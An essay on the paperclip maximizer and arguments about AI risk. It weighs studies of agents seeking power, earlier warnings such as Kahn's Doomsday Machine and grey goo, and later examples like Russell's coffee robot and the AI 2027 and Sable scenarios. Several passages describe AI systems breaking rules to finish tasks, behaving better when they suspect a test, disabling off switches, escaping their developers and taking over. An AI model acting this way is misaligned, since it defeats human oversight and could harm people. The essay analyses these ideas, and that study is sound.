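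Both studies tested models on short jobs in simulated offices, and stronger models have appeared since. The *SysAdmin* reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge cleared, so they may have missed some cases. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Instrumental Choices*, one Gemini run included the remark, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The researchers found clear signs of this suspicion in only 11 runs, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

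The biggest uncertainty is how agents will behave on longer and harder tasks. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged power-seeking in 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. One of the Grok models had the cleanest record partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts. If developers make agents more persistent, they may lose some of the safety that comes from giving up.

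*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the worry about reinforcement learning on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers had released snapshots from different stages of training. At each of 16 stages, the model was given the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025). The tasks invite a model to reason about things like evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behavior, and another AI judges whether it did.

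After the model had learned from example answers, 25% of its responses showed such reasoning. The share rose to 38% after training on preferences between answers, before reinforcement learning began. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. Of the 76 tasks, 13 that had drawn such reasoning after the first stage no longer did by the end, and three others now did. A larger version of the model ended at 22%, down from 36%.

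This is evidence against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning makes a model more like a paperclip maximizer. But the training rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, and the benchmark measures what a model writes, so the result is weak evidence about long-running agents rewarded for changing things in the world. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak and 88% at the end, so the fall is better established than the exact height of the peak.

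### How likely is a bad goal?

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized treating an AI's goal as a random draw. Most possible ways of building an airplane, he said, involve at least one open window. With ten windows, only one of the 1,024 combinations of open and closed has them all closed. Nobody concludes that airlines will fly with the windows open, because engineers don't choose combinations at random.

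The same problem affects some of the formal work on power-seeking. Thorstad examines a mathematical model by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who tried to show that, in a certain sense, most goals favor keeping options open. In a simplified example, an agent can take a path that ends in shutdown or a path that leads to three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, the agent avoids shutdown three times out of four. If training makes shutting down on request the favorite nine times out of ten, the agent avoids shutdown only one time in ten. The counting is sound in both cases, but we need information about the training to know which case applies.

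Thorstad also notes that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued people's green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it outweighs everything people would lose.

Grace thinks that small errors may be harmless because people's values differ, so a range of values is acceptable. She compares an AI that learns values with one that learns to draw faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but that is a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. AI image generators learn from examples, and almost none of their faces have such obvious errors.

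One good reply to the comparison with image generators is that a generator has to produce typical faces, while a maximizer looks for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like the typical case. Yudkowsky used this reasoning to get from a trained goal to tiny molecular shapes. The reply is only as strong as the case that the AI would be a maximizer.

The other reply doesn't depend on it. Everyone on board would notice an open window, but nobody can yet check an AI's goals as easily. Grace grants that training could produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' goal, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Garfinkel's comparison shows that people can select for safe designs if they can tell which ones are safe, but it is still unclear whether AI developers will be able to tell.

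### What a simple case can hide

Garfinkel's broader complaint was that the classic arguments depend on toy thought experiments and vague concepts such as "optimization power", which he doubted were strong evidence. A toy case can make an assumption easy to miss. The paperclip story, for example, begins with one machine already far ahead of everyone else. Garfinkel thought that abilities might instead spread gradually among many systems, so that people would see minor failures before major ones and have time to respond. The fake database program and the raided budget look like such minor failures.

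Another assumption is that the machine will improve itself. An AI Frontiers article co-written by Peter Salib recounts his argument that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, since it would face the same alignment problem people face now. This makes runaway self-improvement less certain, but an AI could avoid the problem by running more copies of itself, as the machines do in the comparison of paperclips with pi.

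*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges goal preservation by arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep the goals it has. If so, an AI's rationality alone doesn't imply that it will defend its goals. Developers could still build an AI that defends them, on purpose or by accident.

Grace objects that the argument leaves out quantities. Some forces push AI systems to pursue goals more consistently, and enough consistency would be dangerous, but nobody has measured how strong the forces are or how much consistency is enough. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, October 2026) goes further, arguing that the idea may be too unclear to have made any meaningful prediction about the real world.

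Arepo's criticism is too strong if it covers every version of the idea. "Agents will break rules more often when doing so helps them finish a task" is a clear prediction, and *Instrumental Choices* supports it. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that their results don't show agents with different final goals converging on the same behavior. The results provide even less evidence about how far an agent would go, which the case for catastrophe depends on.

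The usual defense of a toy case is that nobody offers it as proof, and that the missing details can be restored, as a physicist can add friction back to a simplified problem. Bensinger and colleagues defend each step of the longer argument separately, so critics can answer each one. This defense works for people who have read the longer argument, but Garfinkel worried that much of it didn't exist. In 2020 he knew of little detailed writing on the subject besides Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, although the concern had already guided millions of dollars in donations and many people's careers. He still supported more work on AI safety, because the risk was plausible and few people were studying it.

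### Do thought experiments tell us about machines?

The writer Erik Larson makes a more general objection in an October 2026 essay in Engelsberg Ideas, arguing that the paperclip maximizer reveals more about people's intuitions and fears than about AI. He compares it with older thought experiments, including one from 1714 in which the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill. A visitor would find parts pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. Larson says people are free to reject Leibniz's conclusion. They have reason to, since the argument depends on what the visitor expects a perception to look like.

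The paperclip story works partly by provoking horror or amusement. Many readers decide by feel whether a superintelligence would really be indifferent to people, or whether a very strange plan is too far-fetched to consider. But the claim that more machines make more paperclips is arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on how readers feel.

Larson's examples also include Albert Einstein, who at 16 wondered what he would see if he ran alongside a beam of light. That question gradually led to special relativity, a theory that physicists could test. Instrumental convergence has begun to develop in the same way, as researchers now test it in experiments whose measurements could contradict it. The results so far concern much weaker systems than Bostrom's, so Larson is right that people still rely heavily on judgment about superintelligence.

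### Which premises are weaker now

Real systems differ from the paperclip maximizer in ways that weaken two premises. The one weakened most is that the agent people build will probably have a goal that leaves out human welfare. Goals that come from human writing and from training on human preferences aren't picked at random, and slightly wrong goals may be tolerable. The other premise is that the agent will pursue resources and survival without limit. In the tests, models usually followed the rules, even when that meant failing. Both premises could become more plausible if reinforcement learning on long tasks produces more persistent agents, or if models are hiding goals that these tests can't detect.

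The other premises are unaffected. A superintelligence with a worthless goal is still possible, because evidence about how developers train today's models doesn't limit what other methods could produce. Resources and survival still help with almost any goal, and people still depend on land, energy and matter that a machine could use for something else. The tests also don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligence, or whether people could stop one with a bad goal, since none of the models involved was remotely able to overpower its operators.

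## What happened when earlier warnings were reduced to one striking image?

Before the paperclip maximizer, nuclear strategists and nanotechnologists had seen people remember a warning mainly for one strange image and overlook the argument behind it.

### The Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn was a physicist who studied nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* grew out of 12 hours of lectures and sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010). In it, Kahn argued against massive retaliation, the American threat to answer a Soviet attack or other serious provocation with an all-out nuclear strike.

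Herman Kahn asked readers to imagine a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. The United States buries it thousands of feet underground, at a cost of perhaps $10 billion, and links it to a computer that reads hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets off the device. Air Force Magazine reprinted part of the chapter describing it in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

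Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first four, and he wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, it would seem the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack. Anyone who judges a deterrent only by how terrible and certain it is should therefore want to build it. Hardly anyone does, because if it failed to deter, it would kill everybody, with no chance for a person to step in. Even under human control, it would give a few people the power of life and death over the whole world.

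Kahn then described a sillier version, "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry", in which the computer follows world affairs and the Americans write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, with the end of the world as the penalty for any violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and write their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a Doomsday Machine.

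Kahn's real target was what he called the Homicide Pact, an arrangement in which each side automatically destroys the other if deterrence fails. Many people already accepted something like this. Kahn thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

Like the paperclip maximizer, the Doomsday Machine was a stylized example. Kahn called his devices "idealized (almost caricaturized)", much as Bostrom later warned readers that they were getting a cartoonish sketch.

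### Kahn becomes Dr. Strangelove

Many readers thought Kahn was recommending the horrors he described. The mathematician James R. Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" in Scientific American. Time's *Science* column complained that Kahn discussed the machine's political uses "as calmly as if it were a bug killer". Other readers concluded the opposite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) noted that Ralph Lapp had classed Kahn with the supporters of disarmament.

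There is little evidence, though, that critics thought Kahn wanted to build the machine. Newman was attacking the whole book, and a reader who understood the Doomsday Machine could still have good reasons to object to Kahn. He claimed that, with adequate preparation, most survivors of a nuclear war could lead normal and happy lives, and he suggested that New Yorkers could shelter in caverns. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, who wrote a book about Kahn, thought that critics had slandered him but also that his civil defense plans were far-fetched.

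Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) tied the doomsday machine to a character. The historian Paul Boyer explains in the Arms Control Association's *"Dr. Strangelove" at 40* that Kubrick originally planned a serious film of *Two Hours to Doom*, a 1958 novel by the disarmament campaigner Peter George. The novel had a Soviet doomsday machine two years before Kahn's book. Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's colleague at RAND, says in *Omnicide* that Kubrick took the name and the concept from Kahn. Kubrick probably drew on both the novel and Kahn, since he read Kahn closely, met him, and reused some of his lines.

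In the film, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has built a doomsday machine but hasn't told anyone yet. One bomber gets through and the machine destroys the world. Dr. Strangelove, the president's science adviser and a former Nazi, praises the machine because its automatic process "rules out human meddling" (quoted in Lindley, 2009). Kahn had rejected the machine for that same reason. The plot supports Kahn's argument, but the character who defends the machine is a mad strategist whom many viewers took to be Kahn.

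Sources disagree about whether Kubrick meant Dr. Strangelove to be Kahn. Linda Hall Library says he clearly didn't, although the film mentions a "Bland Corporation". Ellsberg lists Kahn as one of several inspirations, along with the physicist Edward Teller, Henry Kissinger and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Kubrick's intention made little difference to Kahn's reputation. In July 1965 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books introduced him with "He is Dr. Strangelove", before conceding that he might not be such a monster.

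*Fail-Safe*, a serious film starring Henry Fonda about an accidental nuclear attack, came out the same year as Kubrick's black comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. Boyer says that *Fail-Safe* didn't capture the public imagination, while *Dr. Strangelove* became a classic.

Kahn liked *Dr. Strangelove* and jokingly asked Kubrick for a royalty. He also defended his own style. In his 1962 book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, he wrote that humor is often the clearest way to make a point and that people in a state of horror are poor analysts. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962), an extract from that book, points out that nobody expects a surgery textbook to caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor". In an October 1961 letter, which a magazine ran under the heading *On Thermonuclear War*, he explained that he had written the book of that name for professional students of strategy, who would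 have found his arguments less persuasive if he had dwelt on moral revulsion. That may be true, but the book sold 30,000 copies and had many other readers. By 1965 he was dismissing the doomsday machine as impractical.

Kahn had been sure that neither superpower would build a Doomsday Machine, but Ellsberg argues that both ended up with something close to one. In a war, their missiles and bombers would set hundreds of cities on fire, and the smoke could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests and starve most of humanity. Scientists first published papers on this "nuclear winter" in 1983, and its severity is still disputed. Ellsberg himself doesn't expect it to kill everyone. But he rightly points out that neither country set out to acquire this capability. Kahn made a good prediction about his device, but it was a poor reason to feel safe. The same is true of the prediction that nobody would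 ask an AI for paperclips.

### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described "assemblers", robots the size of bacteria that would build products molecule by molecule. He imagined one that could also copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days, if they didn't run out of raw materials, they would outweigh the Earth.

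Drexler gave the name "gray goo" to machines able to wipe out life, though he said they need be neither gray nor gooey. He chose the name to make the point that such machines might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he imagined artificial plants that outcompete real ones and fill the biosphere with "an inedible foliage". Like the paperclip maximizer, gray goo destroys everything without malice and leaves something worthless behind, but it doesn't need to be intelligent.

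Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, said he had included the worst case because he feared people would be so taken with benefits such as curing cancer that they would ignore the risks. He expected it to cause some discomfort, but didn't expect swarms of tiny robots to dominate the public's idea of nanotechnology.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted Drexler's warning in a widely read *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy wanted people to give up developing the most dangerous technologies, especially those that can copy themselves. Two years later, the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny flying robots infect people and, according to University of Toronto Magazine, cause them to melt.

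In Scientific American in 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers can't work, because a machine that controlled every atom in a chemical reaction would need more "fingers" than there is room for, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that assemblers wouldn't need such fingers, since the enzymes in living cells manage without them. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley complained that Drexler and his circle had "scared our children".

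In 2004 Drexler gave up a premise of his own warning, that molecular manufacturing needs machines that copy themselves. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he argued that simple robot arms in a factory would be more practical. An arm removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The laws of physics still allowed a runaway replicator, but someone would have to go to great trouble to build one on purpose. Phoenix was more worried that such factories could make ordinary weapons in unprecedented quantities and start an arms race. The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

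A month later, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology that the government had commissioned. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about the tiny particles that manufacturers were already making, because little was known about how the particles affected health.

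Drexler said that if he could go back 20 years he would still describe the risks, but would choose "a less appealingly alliterative term" than "grey goo". He thought a term such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have had a lower profile. No doubt it would have, but fewer people would have repeated it, so it would also have done less to make people consider the risks, which was why he had described the worst case.

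Drexler claimed that scientists in related fields were so keen to distance themselves from grey goo that they falsely denied his original ideas, and that the resulting quarrel hindered research. He is describing his own field and his own critics, so his account needs independent support, which is hard to find. Funding for nanotechnology in the broad sense grew quickly, with annual spending by the US government's main program rising from under half a billion dollars in 2001 to more than a billion in 2005. Little of that money went to Drexler's kind of manufacturing, but Smalley's chemical objections alone could explain this.

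The harm to the wider warning is easier to see. Drexler pointed to a Sydney Morning Herald article that reported him as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that its use in weapons was a far more serious danger. His concern about an arms race had become secondary to the news that grey goo was no longer considered a threat.

### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, living through a nuclear war. The film shows a real city and real weapons, with no imaginary device. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) puts the audience at more than 100 million.

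President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about six weeks before ABC aired it. In his diary, he called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). He also wrote that ABC hadn't sold any of the film's 25 advertising spots and that he could see why.

Historians disagree about how much the film *The Day After* changed Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union. Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of fall 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. An academic interviewed for The Open University's *The Day After 40 Years On* thinks the film reflected the mood of the time more than it changed policy. Reagan did become more conciliatory from that fall, but especially after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

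The rest of the diary entry supports the more cautious view. Mental Floss quotes Reagan as writing that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Gizmodo concludes that he thought the film vindicated his tough policy. The film could have shaken him and still seemed to support what he was already doing. Craig's claim is also hard to test, because the film was only one of several alarming events that fall. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in November a NATO exercise worried Moscow.

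The evidence on ordinary viewers is also mixed. Quick polls after the broadcast suggested that it had changed few minds, but Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) disputed this in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward, and they asked about more than policy, including how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. A film could make someone more likely to act on their opinion of missiles without changing that opinion. But nearly everyone knew about the broadcast, so even a before-and-after survey can't fully separate the effect of watching it from the effect of the discussion around it.

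### What the paperclip has in common with them

| | Had the harm happened before? | Who made the image famous? | What did its author do later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Machine | Nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities, but nobody had built such a machine | Kubrick, more than Kahn | Defended his style and dismissed the machine as impractical |
| Grey goo | No | Joy, novelists and journalists | Regretted the name and gave up a premise |
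| *The Day After* | Nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities | ABC, which made it | Had no separate argument for the image to distort |
| Paperclip maximizer | No, apart from small failures of a similar kind | Journalists, critics and a game designer | Bostrom reused it, while Yudkowsky complained about the popular version |

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) counts the nuclear war film *The Day After* as a success in changing public opinion and policy, and attributes this largely to living memory. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of other cities. An AI takeover has no such precedent, which is a difficulty for realistic AI scenarios as well as for the paperclip example.

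Hiroshima and Nagasaki can't fully explain the difference, because Kahn's readers knew about them too, and in 1960 the memory was fresher. Kahn was also warning about weapons that already existed. But his readers had to work out how an absurd machine related to real policy, whereas ABC's viewers only had to imagine the same thing happening to their own city. *Fail-Safe* suggests that realism alone isn't enough. *The Day After* reached so many people partly because it was free to watch at home on one of only three big networks.

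Other people took over the images Kahn and Drexler had created and used them for different purposes. Kubrick wanted to satirize nuclear strategists, Crichton wanted a thriller, and Joy wanted to stop research that Drexler hoped to see done safely. ABC controlled what its film showed, but Reagan drew his own conclusions from it.

Correcting the record did little for either Yudkowsky or Drexler. Specialists proposed "global ecophagy" as a more accurate name for grey goo, but like "squiggle maximizer", it never caught on widely. Drexler's case also shows that a correction can be mistaken for a retraction of the whole warning. Yudkowsky objected to how people read the paperclip story but stood by the danger, whereas Drexler withdrew part of the story itself, and some newspapers took this to mean that there had never been much to worry about.

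These cases can't show how often a striking image harms a warning, because people remember them for their images. They leave out warnings that had no memorable image and that the public never noticed.

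## What replaced the paperclip, and is it more credible?

Many people who took AI risk seriously also disliked the paperclip story. Since the mid-2010s they have tried to replace it with household robots, a famous film, long scenarios with specific dates and, most recently, the news.

### A request for a better example

The software engineer Jeff Kaufman kept meeting people who didn't think superintelligence deserved much attention and who wanted an example of what could go wrong. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Kaufman (2017) wrote that he had never seen one he could imagine happening, and that the examples all seemed "kind of silly".

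He quoted five examples. Two were the paperclip maximizer, which he was fairly sure nobody had meant to be realistic, and a machine that calculates pi. In a third, from a MIRI research agenda, an AI looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might fill the world with robotic laboratories and ruin the biosphere. In a fourth, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, a drug company tells its algorithms to reduce the incidence of cancer. They design a drug that prevents cancer for years and then kills everyone who has taken it, because dead people don't get cancer. The last was Urban's handwriting robot. Its engineers connect it to the internet for an hour, a month later everyone on Earth is dead, and the robot covers the planet with stacks of notes reading "We love our customers."

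Kaufman complained that critics could answer every one of these stories by asking why anybody would do that, or "why wouldn't you just" do something else, and that they then lost interest. The stories aren't equally weak, though. In Urban's, sensible engineers break their own rule about the internet because competitors are close behind them. The cancer story is harder to defend, since its algorithms are clever enough to plan a worldwide poisoning years ahead and still take "reduce cancer" literally. Kaufman later heard that 80,000 Hours might replace the cancer story.

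He thought other existential risks were much easier to illustrate. Cegłowski opened his talk, published on Idle Words, with a good example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The idea was outlandish, but physicists knew how much energy two nitrogen atoms release when they fuse, so they could calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Nobody can do the same calculation for a superintelligence, so an example of AI catastrophe has to persuade by seeming plausible, which is a much less reliable test.

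### Robots with ordinary jobs

One replacement for the paperclip maximizer involved no catastrophe. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, uses the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera. It might learn about mops by pushing a wet one into an electrical socket, or use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. The paper argues that researchers can discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative.

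The reason to build a cleaning robot is obvious. The example also gave engineers problems they could simulate on a small scale and try to fix. But it has almost nothing to do with extinction. A reader could accept the whole paper and still conclude that AI needs only the kind of safety engineering that lifts and lawnmowers need.

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who imagined the AI that gives people tumors, also used an everyday example to explain the larger worry. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he describes a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This illustrates instrumental convergence with a goal that people really would give a machine.

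Critics still objected to Russell's coffee robot. In the fall of 2019 Russell argued about it on Facebook with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Russell described a very simple mathematical world in which the robot is rewarded only for coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan in that world always includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference. LeCun thought that engineers would build in safeguards against hurting people. This is Kaufman's "why wouldn't you just" objection again, and it is fairly strong here because a safeguard for a coffee robot sounds easy to write.

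Russell agreed that the robot's design was the problem, but proposed solving it differently, by making the machine unsure what people want. As an invented example, suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner would welcome its plan, which would be worth 1, and a 20% chance that the plan would do harm worth −5. If it goes ahead regardless, it can expect 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If it leaves its off switch alone and the owner stops only the harmful plan, it can expect 0.8. A robot that is certain its plan is good expects 1 by going ahead. If the owner might switch it off by mistake, it expects slightly less, so it would rather disable the switch. The paperclip maximizer has no such doubts about its goal, which is one reason the machine in the story seems impossible to stop.

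In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2026) uses the much older story of the king whose wish turned his food to gold. The piece, an excerpt from his book *God AI*, appeared on December 5. Its introduction describes the danger as a poorly thought-out prompt to an advanced AI. The comparison is easy to understand because most readers know Midas and many now write prompts. But like the factory version of the paperclip story, it wrongly suggests that careful wording would be enough.

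### Is it like *The Terminator*?

Most people already had an example of AI risk from James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator* and its sequels, and specialists spent years telling them it was the wrong one. Yudkowsky told Sam Harris in 2018 that people on every side were tired of journalists illustrating every article on the subject with a picture of the Terminator. The *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in March 2021 that such films had damaged work on AI risk, because people imagined robots with a deep hatred of humanity and thought the whole idea was ridiculous.

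In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the blogger skluug (2022) answered Piper by going back to the scripts, and found no sign in them that Skynet, the military computer network that starts the war, hates people. In the first film, Skynet decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, so it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Skynet wants to survive because it can't do its job otherwise, and it reasons about the off switch just as Russell's coffee robot does. The blogger suspected that specialists disowned the film mainly to avoid sounding silly, which seemed both dishonest and shortsighted. Listeners who are told that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then that machines may exterminate humanity, will wonder what the speaker is hiding.

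The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper on that podcast, took the same side. *The case for Terminator analogies* (Yglesias, 2022) argued that the useful part of the films happens mostly offscreen, when Skynet goes to war, and that the androids with shotguns are a distraction. Yglesias also liked the third film, in which blowing up one laboratory only delayed Skynet, because armed forces compete and another program takes over. He said he wasn't sure whether public awareness of the problem mattered much.

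Unlike the paperclip story, the Terminator films show why people would build such a machine and hand control to it, and they show somebody trying to turn it off. But because Skynet is a weapon, viewers can reasonably conclude that the mistake was to automate the nuclear arsenal, and they learn nothing about how a harmless goal could lead to the same outcome. The films also make the war a fairly even fight, because the plot needs one.

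People who want to dismiss the danger have also used the comparison. Butterick, in *Domination*, describes a US congressman who wanted light regulation and said that AI's possible harms do not include "an army of evil robots". Butterick calls this the Skynet fallacy. Humanoid soldiers would be an expensive way to fight, so an AI that wanted power would choose something cheaper, and ruling out robot armies removes very little of the danger. In their 2019 article "Don't Fear the Terminator", LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive because evolution made them that way, and that machines have no such history. This is a serious argument about instinct, but neither Skynet nor the coffee robot depends on a survival instinct.

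### Scenarios with dates and names

In April 2025 a small group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, the most detailed attempt so far to meet Kaufman's request. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped make it readable. *AI 2027* describes events month by month at a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next.

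By the fall of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that a model called Agent-4 is misaligned, and a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using it, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. People come to depend on the successor, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can understand, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

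*AI 2027* answers "why would you?" at almost every step, usually by pointing to competition with a rival. Agent-4's goals are a mix of things that training happened to reinforce, which is close to what Yudkowsky said he had meant by paperclips. Nobody asks it for anything absurd, but the bad ending is still absurd. The AI fills offices with creatures bred from humans, who spend all day looking at readouts and approving of everything. They closely resemble the tiny mannequins that Yudkowsky described to Hibbard in 2003. It may be hard to imagine what a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would do without the result looking like a joke.

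The scenario reached readers that a philosophy paper would not have, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. It also gave critics a lot to check. A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, criticized the forecast behind the dates. One version of the forecast assumed that the length of task an AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity almost regardless of where it starts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the corrections but thought the forecast was still reasonable overall.

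Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized the ending, arguing that a world with technology good enough for those weapons would also have far better medicine, air filtering and disease surveillance, so killing everyone would be much harder than the story suggests. In the scenario, the implicit answer is that by 2030 people have put AIs in charge of the defenses too. That is consistent, but it makes the catastrophe depend more on how much control people have already given to AIs than on the strength of the weapons.

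Kokotajlo had said that 2027 was the most likely single year for the decisive steps, but that his median estimate was 2028. By the end of 2025 he had moved the median later still. Few readers of a document called *AI 2027* will remember the distinction between the two dates, and sceptics will be able to call the prediction wrong once 2028 arrives. The scenario's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, has held up better than its dates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported in September 2026 that AI's ability to do this had advanced dramatically in a year.

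Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, included their own scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Over three chapters, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it, earns and steals money, recruits people who don't know what they are working for, and releases a virus that causes cancer. It then makes itself indispensable by designing the treatments, and uses up the planet once it no longer needs people.

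Alexander, who reviewed the book favorably overall, thought that this part leaned on a sudden jump in the AI's abilities and read like needlessly dramatic science fiction. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, similarly complained that the book depends on a very fast takeoff and hardly argues for it. Yudkowsky and Soares had already presented Sable's story as only one way things might go. They said that the ending is easier to predict than the path, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

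The comparison with ice explains why refuting one detail of Sable's story doesn't refute the book, but it is less helpful to somebody who doubts the ending. People are sure that ice melts because they have seen it happen many times, and nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything. Confidence in the ending has to come from the book's general argument, which can also be made without a story. The introduction by Bensinger and colleagues, which MIRI wrote independently of the book, relies on general claims and supports them with examples such as Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within about a year.

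### What detail costs

Each added step makes a detailed scenario less likely, as each added condition does for the basilisk. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. A reader who finds each of those steps very likely should still think the scenario probably won't happen.

| Steps in the story | Each step 80% likely | 90% | 95% |
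|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |

People tend to feel the opposite. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The two events together can't be likelier than the suspension alone, since they include it. But the typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe.

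Tversky and Kahneman published this with several similar experiments in 1983 and called the error the conjunction fallacy. The best-known experiment is about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Later psychologists objected that people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. That objection doesn't apply to the Istanbul result, because no forecaster saw both questions.

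In 2008 Yudkowsky used the Istanbul experiment to warn readers about detailed stories of the future. The experiment gives honest writers a reason to leave detail out, though it also gives anyone trying to persuade a reason to add it. But it doesn't show that detail always persuades, because forecasters in 1982 were already worried about Poland and found the added event natural. The detail in Urban's story, such as a nanotechnological massacre, was unfamiliar, and Kaufman found the story silly even though it was by far the longest of his five examples.

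Sceptics also read scenarios differently from forecasters filling in a questionnaire. They look for the weakest step, and a story with 20 steps gives them 20 places to object. Buterin, for example, could accept nearly everything in *AI 2027* and still reject the ending.

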